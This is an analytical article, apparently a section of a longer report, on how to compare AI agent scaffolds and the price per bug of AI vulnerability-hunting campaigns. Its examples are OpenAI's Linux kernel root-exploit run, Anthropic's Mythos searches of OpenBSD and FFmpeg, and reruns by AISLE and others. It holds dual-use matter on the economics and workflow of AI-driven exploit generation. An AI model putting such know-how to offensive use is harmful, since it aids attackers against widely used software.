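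If scaffolds have different strengths, combining them might solve more tasks than any one of them. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and their own two scaffolds, CAI and GCAI, on 33 Cybench puzzles, all with the same mid-range model, alias2-mini.

| Set-up | Solved, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
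| Codex alone | 15 | $1,713 |
| Claude Code alone | 15 | $5,122 |
| Four scaffolds run separately, solutions pooled | 17 | $8,841 |
| Four at once, stopping at the first success | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four at once, with shared notes | 19 | $5,480 |

The paper concludes that the best scaffold is a combination. It describes the shared-notes system's cost as comparable to Claude Code's, but Codex solved as many puzzles as Claude Code at a third of the cost. The combination solved four more puzzles than Codex and cost $3,767 more, or about $940 per additional puzzle.

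A cost-matched test would give Codex about three attempts at each puzzle, which would cost $5,139. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not run this test. The nearest evidence is an earlier test, under different limits, in which the same model solved 16 of the 33 puzzles with three attempts at each, only one fewer than the four scaffolds solved between them. Much of the benefit of using different scaffolds may therefore come from making more attempts.

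It is also unclear whether the shared notes helped. The paper lists five puzzles that the agents solved with shared notes but not without them. CAI solved three of the five without ever reading or writing a note, so those successes must have come from ordinary variation between runs or some other difference in the set-up. The paper also reports one puzzle lost, but five gains and one loss would bring the total to 21, not 19.

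The scaffolds did not have equal budgets either. All had the same time limit, but CAI was also limited to $10 and 100 turns. GCAI restarted after each failure until time ran out, so one GCAI run could contain several attempts. The dollar totals match a flat price of $5 per million tokens, with no discount for cached text, so they add no information beyond the token counts.

An appendix to the paper gives conflicting results, in which Codex alone solves 20 puzzles for $740 and the four scaffolds together solve 29. The main results are labelled as coming after a fix to the anti-cheating measures, so the appendix may describe earlier runs. Until someone repeats the experiment, 19 against 15 is weak evidence that cooperation between scaffolds is worth the money.

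### Scaffold and effort on the same targets

*SWE-Test* shows larger scaffold effects and has more tasks. In each of its 60 tasks, the agent has up to 24 hours to write an input that makes a real C or C++ program take a chosen branch in its code. This resembles triggering a suspected bug. The table shows pass rates when the agent could check how close each input came to reaching the branch.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Maker's own scaffold |
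|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | |

GLM-5.2 led in Claude Code, but DeepSeek passed twice as often as GLM-5.2 in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. Kimi and Qwen did better in their makers' scaffolds than in Terminus 2, but both did about twice as well in Claude Code, which another company built for its own models.

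More activity did not explain these gaps. Kimi made a median of 242.5 tool calls per run in Terminus 2 and 68 in Kimi Code, where it passed more often. Each configuration had one trial per target, and the pass rates exclude trials that produced no score. Kimi's 3.7% in Terminus 2 is a single success, which implies only about 27 scored trials. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large from 35%.

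*SWE-Test* also varied the reasoning effort of GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. With feedback, the model passed 15 of the 60 targets at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without feedback, it passed 4, 2 and 11. High effort helped in both cases, but medium effort had no clear benefit. If the low and high runs with feedback were separate samples, a difference of eight passes would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

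The benchmark's main ranking uses each model's default effort. At its default, GLM-5.1 passed 23.3% and came last of the seven models tested in Claude Code. At high effort it passed 38.3%, which would have placed it third against the other models' default scores. That comparison is unfair to the other models, whose scores might also rise at high effort, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on a setting that readers may never see.

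*SWE-Test* does not give the cost of each setting, so the gain from high effort may come only from using more tokens. If high effort costs three times as much as low effort, it should be compared with three low-effort attempts per target. Together, those attempts would solve 25% of the targets if the model always solved the same ones, and 58% if each attempt had the same 25% chance on every target. High effort solved 38%, which is between the two, so the data cannot show which setting is the better use of the money.

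Running two models at the same named effort setting does not ensure that they do the same amount of reasoning. Li and colleagues requested high effort throughout but warn that the same label may allow different amounts of reasoning in different scaffolds. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and some other models at "high", while many of the rest had no comparable setting. A fairer method is to run each model at several effort levels, plot success against tokens or dollars, and compare the curves at equal budgets.

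### Scaffold effects and run-to-run noise

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) show in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that noise can easily be mistaken for a scaffold effect. They tested three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. But they ran each combination only once on each of 15 tasks, so 0.267 represents four tasks. The researchers say that noise between single trials was about as large as the observed differences, and none of their significance tests found a reliable effect.

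The paper's other experiment shows that a scaffold can hide differences between models. In a data-collection benchmark, the original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones, average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale up to 1. A bug-hunting scaffold that automatically ran a fuzzer and submitted every crash could hide differences between models in the same way.

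Larger studies disagree about whether the choice of scaffold affects scores as much as the choice of model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites results from the coding benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench in which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks and found that scaffolds mattered much less. The best and worst models differed by 0.451 in score, and the best and worst scaffolds by 0.087.

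Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. The Harbor analysis estimates one effect for each scaffold across all models, so a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another can appear to have no effect. Results from Li and colleagues on 63 command-line tasks show how much an average can hide:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 33.5 |
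| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 30 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 27.5 |
| Maker's own | 31 | 35 | |

The averages for the four shared scaffolds differ by at most six tasks, but Claude's own results differ by 17. Statisticians call this an interaction, and *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds, measures it for each pair:

interaction = pair's score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

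Across only these two models and the four shared scaffolds, the interaction for Claude in OpenHands is 36 − 25.75 − 33.5 + 29.875, or about 6.6 tasks more than the averages predict. The size of an interaction depends on which models are in the table. In *Harness-Bench*, removing one model cut the interaction between GLM-5.3-Flash and the Goose scaffold from 4.62 points to 1.92.

### Four ways to compare models

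In the table above, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also depends on the design of the comparison. If an evaluator runs every model in one shared scaffold, GPT could trail Claude by 5 tasks (OpenHands) or lead by 19 (PI). If each model runs in its maker's scaffold, GPT leads by 4. If every model runs in every shared scaffold, GPT leads by about 8 on average. If each model runs in its best scaffold in the table, GPT leads by only 2. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so leads of 2, 4 or 5 could be due to chance, but a lead of 19 almost certainly isn't.

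A shared scaffold is the simplest design because it keeps tools, prompts and stopping rules the same. The main objection is that companies train models to use their own tools, so an unfamiliar scaffold understates what a model can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Li et al., 2026) supports this with results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to real software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper also cites an experiment in which further training improved a model by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in its maker's scaffold. One explanation is that the model had already learned to use its maker's tools.

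But the maker's scaffold is often not the best one for its model. On Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra, though Claude Code was the best for Claude on two. Kimi and Qwen did better in Claude Code than in their own makers' scaffolds. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests on *BountyBench*, Codex exploited 32.5% of the flaws and Claude Code 57.5%, while custom agents exploited between 40% and 67.5%. The agents used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

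Running each model in its maker's scaffold also changes the model and the scaffold at the same time. Buyers can use the result to compare the products available to them, but it does not show that one model is better at finding bugs, because its maker may have written a better scaffold. A claim about the models requires evidence that the result holds when the scaffold changes.

Running every model in every scaffold gives that evidence, but it is expensive. If each combination costs $3,550, as in the earlier estimate for 71 tasks, five models in four scaffolds would cost $71,000. Running each model in one shared scaffold and in its maker's own would cost about half as much. If one model leads clearly in both setups, the evaluator can be more confident that the lead comes from the model. If the order changes between them, the ranking depends on the scaffold.

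Evaluators who want to give each model its best scaffold should choose it on one set of tasks and test it on another. Otherwise the winning score will include some luck, and models tried in more scaffolds will have more chances to benefit from it. *Harness-Bench* uses held-out tasks to compare choosing one scaffold for all models with choosing one for each. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds support for choosing one scaffold for all models on average, but recommends using model-specific results when the evaluator knows which model will run.

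Equal tuning means adapting a scaffold to each model with the same effort. *MetaVul* (2026) automates this for a task in which the agent must tell vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. It starts from one scaffold and repeatedly revises it based on results. The gains reached 23.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 on validation tasks and 25.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash on held-out tasks. Gains of that size could reverse many published rankings, so an evaluator who tunes the scaffold for only one model can easily determine which model ranks first.

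Equal tuning effort is hard to define. Two models might get the same number of revisions, the same budget in dollars or the same hours from an engineer, and each rule favours some models over others. A cheaper model gets more trials for the same money, and an engineer will make faster progress with a model they know well. The starting scaffold may also suit one model better. Automated tuning with a fixed number of revisions removes the differences between engineers, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a better-suited starting scaffold.

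### Whether tuning belongs in the bill

Published costs usually leave out tuning. Lu and Chen state that their totals cover the selected runs but not development. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built GCAI by having a language model repeatedly rewrite its code, and kept only versions that scored better on Cybench tasks. The $1,279 they report for GCAI covers the 33 final runs but none of the runs that produced the scaffold. Tuning on tasks from the same benchmark could also have raised GCAI's score, although it solved only 10 puzzles.

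A buyer can spread this fixed cost over later runs, so it matters less to a company that scans code every day than to a team with one product. If someone has already published the tuned scaffold, anyone who downloads it avoids the cost, including attackers.

If a comparison of models includes tuning in the cost of each run, the result depends on how many runs the evaluator made. It is better to report the tuning cost separately, including discarded versions and engineers' hours, and to give every model the same tuning budget. If a developer spends $50,000 preparing one model's scaffold and nothing on the other's, the comparison is not cost-matched, even if both models then cost $20 per task to run.

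## Bug-hunting campaigns that publish a price

Most of the experiments so far used tasks chosen in advance, so evaluators could report a success rate. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the Linux kernel contains, so a company that searches it can report only how many it found and how much it spent. Dividing the spending by the number of finds gives a price per bug. OpenAI, Anthropic and the security company depthfirst have all published such prices, which range from about $50 to more than $1,000. Much of that variation comes from differences in what each company counted as a find.

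### One bill, four prices

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline that searched the Linux kernel for privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a machine gain full administrator (root) control. The run cost $1,213,430 in API fees and used a cybersecurity model that OpenAI had not yet released.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) summarises the pipeline's stages. Scout agents chose parts of the code to audit, and analyst agents flagged suspicious logic there. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine. Exploit agents tried to turn the real ones into working attacks, and the pipeline drafted patches for people to review.

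Fewer flaws remained after each stage, so the price per flaw depends on the stage at which they are counted. The table divides the total cost by the counts in Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

| What counts as a finding | Number | Bill per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | 2,308 | $526 |
| Flaw reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | $704 |
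| Working root exploit, including variants | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaw with a working root exploit | 948 | $1,280 |

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, uses the strictest count and gives roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. That figure suits readers worried about attackers gaining root. A kernel maintainer might prefer the figure of $704 per reproduced flaw, because a reproduced flaw usually needs fixing even if nobody can gain root with it. For example, the run also produced 291 proofs of concept for leaking information. The figure of $526 per suspected flaw is the hardest to defend as a price per bug, because the pipeline failed to reproduce a quarter of those flaws.

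The lower figures are also poor guides to what the early stages cost. Every row divides the same total bill, which includes writing exploits and patches. Someone who wanted only a list of suspected flaws could stop before that work and pay less. For example, if finding the suspected flaws took 40% of the money, each one would have cost about $210. Calculating the cost per flaw at a given stage requires the spending up to that stage as well as the count.

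An even stricter count would include only flaws that developers have fixed. The pipeline only drafted patches for the nearly 1,000 flaws that Leong writes OpenAI "found and fixed". According to Radar Digital, developers had merged fixes for 61 of the flaws by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, which works out to about $19,900 per fixed flaw. That figure will fall as developers merge more patches, so it depends more on the date of the count than on the pipeline.

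### What the $1.2 million leaves out

Like most published costs, this API bill leaves out the work of building the system, including any earlier runs. OpenAI spent $513,690 on a run in July with an older model. Counting all of that as a development cost of the October run would raise the price per distinct exploit from $1,280 to about $1,820. The higher figure is probably too high, because the July run found flaws of its own.

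The price also excludes human review, which researchers still have to do before sending the results to the kernel's maintainers. If each of the 948 flaws took four hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, review would add about $569,000 and bring the price to $1,880. The four hours are a guess, but even one hour each would add $142,000.

The price of the model also needs care, because OpenAI was pricing its own use of a model that no customer could yet buy. An outsider who wants to repeat the run might not have access to the model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 only to a group of approved customers.

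### Five times as many exploits for twice the money

OpenAI compared the run with the July run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct privilege-escalation flaws. According to Bot Mutiny, both models used the same research scaffold. The new model found 5.7 times as many flaws, but OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much, so the comparison is not cost-matched. The cost per distinct exploit fell from about $3,090 to $1,280, a factor of 2.4.

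Higher spending probably can't explain the whole gain. If GPT-5.6 Sol's finds had risen in direct proportion to its spending, it would have found about 390 flaws for $1,213,430 instead of 948. Finds usually rise more slowly than spending, which would make the gap wider.

The kernel had also changed. Developers had three more months to fix flaws before the October run, which should have made flaws harder for the new model to find, although they also added new code. Unfixed flaws from July were still there for the new model to find, so the 948 may include some of the 166.

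A cost-matched comparison is harder to extract from a pipeline than from a single agent's logs. A pipeline that does most of its searching before it writes any exploits might have produced almost none after spending $513,690, although OpenAI could have produced hundreds with that money if it had planned for the smaller budget. A fairer test would run the entire pipeline on a random 42% of the targets, which would cost about as much as the July run.

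### The $50 run and the $20,000 search

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows a different problem with prices. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the code that acknowledges received network data. An attacker could use the flaw to remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections.

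The scaffold was simple. Each agent ran in Claude Code, inside an isolated container that held the program and its source, with a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." An earlier step ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Each agent focused on a different file, and the most promising files went first. A final agent judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

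About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, a number that Carlini and colleagues say "only makes sense with full hindsight".

The price of finding the flaw includes the other 999 runs as well as the successful $50 run, just as cost per success includes failed attempts. Before the search, nobody knew which file held the flaw or whether an agent would notice it, so a buyer could not have chosen the successful run in advance. One run picked at random would have had about a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw.

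Charging the whole $20,000 to this one flaw is not quite right either, because it also paid for the other findings. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the average is at most about $330 to $560 per finding. That average gives a remote crash of any OpenBSD machine the same weight as the least serious bug on the list. For a buyer who wanted only a flaw at least this serious, $20,000 is the better estimate, because Carlini and colleagues call this the most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD.

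It is still a very rough estimate. One success in a thousand independent runs is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.02% to 0.56%, which at $20 per run means a cost of $3,500 to $113,000 per success. The runs also didn't all have the same chance of success, because each agent looked at a different file. Agents assigned to the right file might find the flaw half the time, while the others might never find it. In that case, most of the money was spent searching the other files, and a defender who already suspected the right one could have found the flaw for perhaps $100.

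### Twenty-one bugs for $1,000

Two companies have each published what it cost them to search for vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to decode and encode media. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs with Mythos Preview. They found a 16-year-old flaw in the decoder for H.264, a common video format, and several other important vulnerabilities.

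depthfirst's *Twenty One Zero-Days in FFmpeg* reports that the company's own agent later found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in FFmpeg for about $1,000, or roughly $48 each. The agent produced an input that demonstrates each flaw, and some flaws were 15 to 20 years old. depthfirst contrasts its $1,000 with Anthropic's $10,000.

Comparing the two total bills doesn't show that depthfirst's agent finds bugs at a tenth of the price. Anthropic could also have stopped after $1,000. Its agents started with the most promising files, so the early runs probably found more bugs per dollar than the later ones. In an invented example, a search makes 1,000 runs at $20 each. The first 200 runs find 25 bugs, at $160 per bug, and the other 800 find 15, at about $1,070 per bug. The whole search averages $500 per bug, but a company that stopped after 200 runs could truthfully publish a price of $160.

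The order of the searches also affects the comparison. Anthropic had reported some of its FFmpeg findings before depthfirst searched, and FFmpeg 8.1 contains fixes for three of them. Those bugs could no longer be found in the new version, which counts in depthfirst's favour. But a published account of where bugs were found can help later searchers choose where to look.

FFmpeg is also an unusual target. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes Google's large-scale fuzzing of the library. Carlini and colleagues call it one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world, yet both companies found more bugs in it. A $48 price there may reflect the number of bugs still in the old media decoders as much as the agent's ability. The same agent could spend $1,000 on a smaller program and find nothing.

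### The cost of checking

None of these prices includes the cost of triage, in which people check whether each report is correct and how much it matters. The largest published estimate of that cost comes from Contrast Security, which sells application-security software. The company estimates that an AI scan of two million lines of code costs about $315 and that triaging the results costs $128,000, about 400 times as much (Smith 2026, *Contrast Security*).

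Contrast has an interest in the result because its data come from monitoring applications while they run, and a high triage cost for code scanners makes that approach look better. The $128,000 must be the product of the number of reports the scan produced, the time taken to check each one and the checkers' hourly pay. At $150 an hour, it would pay for about 850 hours, enough to check 850 reports at one hour each or 210 at four hours each. With the same checking time and pay, a team whose scanner produced a tenth as many reports would spend a tenth as much.

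At ten tokens per line, two million lines are 20 million tokens, so the $315 would cover reading the code once or a few times, but not much testing. At the same rate, scanning 40 million lines, roughly the size of the Linux kernel, would cost $6,300. OpenAI spent more than 190 times that on the kernel, partly to reproduce flaws and build exploits before any person saw them.

The 400-to-1 ratio therefore probably applies to cheap scans whose results people have to check from the beginning. Spending more on the model can reduce the human work, and the total is what matters:

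cost per real bug = (model bill + reports × hours per report × hourly rate) / real bugs

Suppose a quick scan costs $315 and produces 850 reports, of which 50 are real. At one hour per report and $150 an hour, checking them costs $127,500, which brings the total to about $2,560 per real bug. A slower pipeline spends $40,000 on the same code, tests each suspicion and passes on 60 reports, of which 50 are real. Checking those costs $9,000, for a total of $980 per real bug. The slower pipeline costs less than half as much per real bug, even though its model bill is 127 times as large.

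Contrast also found that three AI scanners agreed on only 5% of findings in the same code, and that one scanner, run three times on unchanged code, reproduced 17% of its earlier results. A second scan is therefore likely to produce mostly new reports, and a team that scans again to improve its coverage has to pay to check those too. These figures don't measure false alarms, because two scanners can each find different real bugs.

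Automatic checks remove much of this work for bugs that corrupt memory. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real because a sanitizer had already confirmed each crash. They also report no false positives in the FFmpeg search. Flaws that cause no crash would need more human work.

Confirming a crash doesn't establish how serious the bug is. Anthropic pays outside contractors to validate reports before it sends them to maintainers. The contractors manually reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extend this result to thousands of unreviewed findings and estimate that over a thousand are critical. But they say they send the highest-severity bugs to the contractors, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. Help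 Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that months later, no human had checked most of the model's findings.

Maintainers may judge a flaw's severity differently from those who report it. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recounts a discussion among open-source security developers in February 2026 about more than 500 high-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported with Opus 4.6. Joe Malcolm looked at the three examples in Anthropic's announcement. None appeared to have a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and the fixes for two had not been included in a release. Malcolm asked whether the maintainers considered the flaws less important than Anthropic did, and whether the other findings were similar. Three examples are too few to answer these questions, but they show why a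 count of reports can differ from a count of flaws that maintainers treat as vulnerabilities.

Another participant in the discussion, Eli Schwartz, pointed to a proposed change in OpenSC, a library for smart cards. According to its description, the change replaces a function that code-analysis tools tend to flag. Schwartz thought the developers were replacing it partly to stop the reports, and not necessarily because it was dangerous. If so, the reports took up the developers' time without making the library much safer.

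The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, gives more direct evidence from maintainers. It ended its bug bounty in January 2026 to discourage low-quality reports and reduce the work of validating them. The next month it changed its system for receiving reports, partly to track their quality and ban people who abuse the process. These decisions show that checking had become a serious burden, but not how much it cost. SRLabs, a security consultancy, also says that validating AI findings and working out their context remain the dominant cost when it uses AI in its own audits.

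The companies that produce the reports have begun to do some of the reviewing themselves. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them, because maintainers face more reports with the same limited time. This moves review hours from volunteers to paid staff. A price that counts only API charges would not include those hours, even if there were thousands of them.

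### Why two prices rarely compare

The campaigns in the table all searched real software, but they counted different things.

| Campaign | Model spending | What the company counted | Spending per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Linux kernel, October | $1,213,430 | 948 distinct flaws with root exploits | $1,280 |
| OpenAI, Linux kernel, July | $513,690 | 166 distinct flaws with root exploits | $3,090 |
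| Anthropic, OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | One serious crash and several dozen other findings | At most about $330–560 |
| depthfirst, FFmpeg | About $1,000 | 21 flaws, each with a triggering input | $48 |

The two Linux rows are the closest match, because they share a target, a scaffold and a definition of success. Comparing depthfirst's $48 with OpenAI's $1,280 makes little sense, because depthfirst's result, an input that corrupts memory in a video decoder, is an early step towards an attack, while OpenAI's agents had to gain root access with the system's usual protections on. OpenAI's price also includes drafting a patch.

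Even within one campaign, the bug count can change by a large factor depending on which severities are included. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Counting only those 400 would make any price per bug five times as high. The bounty programme for FFmpeg on YesWeHack offers €500 for a low-severity flaw, €1,000 for a medium one, €2,000 for a high one and €5,000 for a critical one. Twenty-one flaws would earn €10,500 if all were low and €105,000 if all were critical, before any reductions.

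YesWeHack also sensibly pays less for a flaw that resembles one already reported. OpenAI removed duplicates within its own run when it reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 distinct flaws, but overlap with other people's work is harder to handle. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. Radar Digital puts that number at 299, in addition to the 61 with merged fixes and 43 with patches in preparation. If these groups don't overlap, nobody was visibly working on the remaining 545 flaws, which works out to about $2,230 each. Some of the discussions may have started with OpenAI's own reports, so the price of a flaw that was new to the developers is probably between $1,280 and $2,230.

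Similar prices can cover different work because campaigns start from different places. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into one working root exploit for less than $2,000. OpenAI's $1,280 is an average over 948 results, and it includes the cost of finding them and of all the suspected flaws that came to nothing.

Despite these problems, a published price helps show what is affordable. In OpenAI's run, about $1.2 million of model use was enough to find and exploit 948 flaws in one of the world's most important programs. A defender with access to the same model can budget for a search of similar scale by adding the cost of review to that figure. An attacker who needs only one exploit could spend far less. The average of $1,280 per flaw is a poor guide to that attacker's cost, because the easiest exploit may have cost a small fraction of the average.

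Later bugs tend to cost more to find, so the price does not predict the cost of the next one. It also doesn't show how many bugs are left, but a second search of the same code can give a rough estimate. If two independent searches each find 100 confirmed bugs and 20 are the same, the second search found a fifth of the first search's bugs. If it also found a fifth of all the bugs, there are about 500 in total. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. For software the estimate is usually too low, because both searches tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones.

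## Repeat tests of several models on the same software

Searching the same code again with a different system can also show which system finds more vulnerabilities per dollar. In 2026 several companies and independent researchers ran such tests, often to see whether a cheaper model could have found one of the famous vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found. The results depend heavily on how much of the search the testers did before the model started.

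### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026) made the best-known claim, concluding that the system matters more than the model. Fort has an interest in that conclusion as chief scientist of AISLE, a company with its own bug-finding system.

One of Anthropic's main examples was a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. One of its functions copies network data into a buffer with 96 bytes left, without checking the data's length. Fort gave eight small or cheap models that function, told them where the data came from, and asked for vulnerabilities. All eight found the overflow in a single request, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to find because it depends on numbers growing too large and wrapping around. GPT-OSS-120b, a small open model, worked out the whole chain of steps behind it,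 while Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

These models only had to recognise a flaw in code that Fort had already picked out, whereas Mythos Preview had to search for it. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

A model that can recognize a vulnerability should also not report one in safe code. After a reader found that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired function, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, as would a model that calls everything vulnerable, and they flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but its three correct runs on the repaired version are weak evidence, because a model that raises false alarms 63% of the time would still get three in a row right about one time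 in twenty.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared how well models find a vulnerability when given a whole file and when given a single function. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times each with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro named the faulty FreeBSD function as their main finding in all 24 attempts when given only that function, but in just 2 of 24 when given the whole file. The whole-file result depends on the grading, because Opus reached the right function in seven of its eight attempts after first naming a different bug. A reviewer who read past the first bug would have counted those attempts.

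The set-up can change the result a lot, even on a single file. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security company Vidoc got Opus 4.6 to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. The same model missed it in all eight runs of Semgrep's whole-file test. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

AISLE then tried a real search, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. The scanner sends every file to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then rejects weak findings over several rounds. AISLE ran it on the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings remained, and Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD developer confirmed at least one. The model bill was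 under $100, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and all the benchmark runs. That is plausible, because reading FreeBSD's kernel once costs about $15 at the model's input price, assuming ten tokens per line.

This is good evidence that cheap models can find unknown bugs in a large codebase, but weaker evidence that they would have found the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic found. Fort tested the small models on the relevant file alone, and they caught the flaw in one to three runs out of three. Nobody has shown that the flaw would have ranked among the top 40 of several hundred findings.

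In a comment on *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, Fort objects that critics confuse these small experiments with AISLE's record on heavily tested projects such as curl and OpenSSL. That record includes 15 published vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. But AISLE used a range of models for that work, so the record is stronger evidence for the company's system than for small models.

### What the false alarms add to the bill

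An outside rerun of AISLE's scanner shows how much human review a search can require. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with Gemma 4 31B, an open model. The scanner flagged 157 suspected flaws and marked 30 of them as valid. clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the famous flaw. The whole project cost about $12 in model usage.

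The cost of a full scan is:

files × (model cost per file + reports per file × cost of checking one report)

The table applies this to 35,000 files, with a model bill of about $100 and one hour of expert time per report at $150 an hour.

| Reports per file | Reports | Checking cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 350 | $52,500 |
| 5 in 50 | 3,500 | $525,000 |
| 30 in 50 | 21,000 | $3,150,000 |

The first row is close to the "hundreds" that Fort reports, and the last uses clearbluejar's rate. That rate is probably too high for a whole kernel, since the 50 files handle network requests and so look more suspicious than most kernel code. Even in the first row, checking the findings costs over 500 times as much as running the model. Someone who gives a model the right function has one report to check, which costs $150. Reviewing only the top 40 findings costs $6,000, but misses every real bug that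 the scanner ranked lower.

The middle row uses the result of an extra stage that clearbluejar added, in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach each flaw. This stage cut the 30 findings to five. In five trials, clearbluejar gave it the famous flaw, and it kept the flaw each time. The stage may remove fewer false alarms on other code, because clearbluejar, who teaches a course on such pipelines, designed it after reading the false alarms from this test.

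Expensive models also raise false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 30% at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used Mythos and two other leading models. At that rate, an expert checks about 1.4 reports for each real bug, compared with 30 in clearbluejar's run. The code and the definitions differ, but even a quarter of that gap would save far more in expert time than the difference in model bills.

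The same rerun also shows that a single miss is weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw. Gemma missed the famous flaw in the full scan because its analysis relied on a length check that the code does not contain. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of that file 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time.

### An agent that never reached the file

phpIPAM is a web application for managing a network's addresses. Eddie Zhang, a security researcher, tested several tools on a flaw in it that had no public description at the time, so the models could not have memorised it. PentesterLab (2026), which sells security training, recounts the results. Strix, an autonomous agent, missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Leading commercial models found it inconsistently. A local model found it every time, in a simple scaffold that went through the code file by file and used 120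 million tokens.

PentesterLab attributes the difference to coverage, because almost every model spotted the flaw once the review reached the right file. An agent that chooses where to look can use its whole budget on other files, while a list of files guarantees that the model sees each one. That guarantee helps more when the flaw is visible in one file than when finding it requires reading two files together.

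But the local model also used twice as many tokens, so the test doesn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of budget. Strix might have reached the file with another 60 million tokens. A fairer test would give both systems 120 million tokens and run each several times. PentesterLab describes a single Strix run, and even a system that finds a flaw in half its runs could miss it in one.

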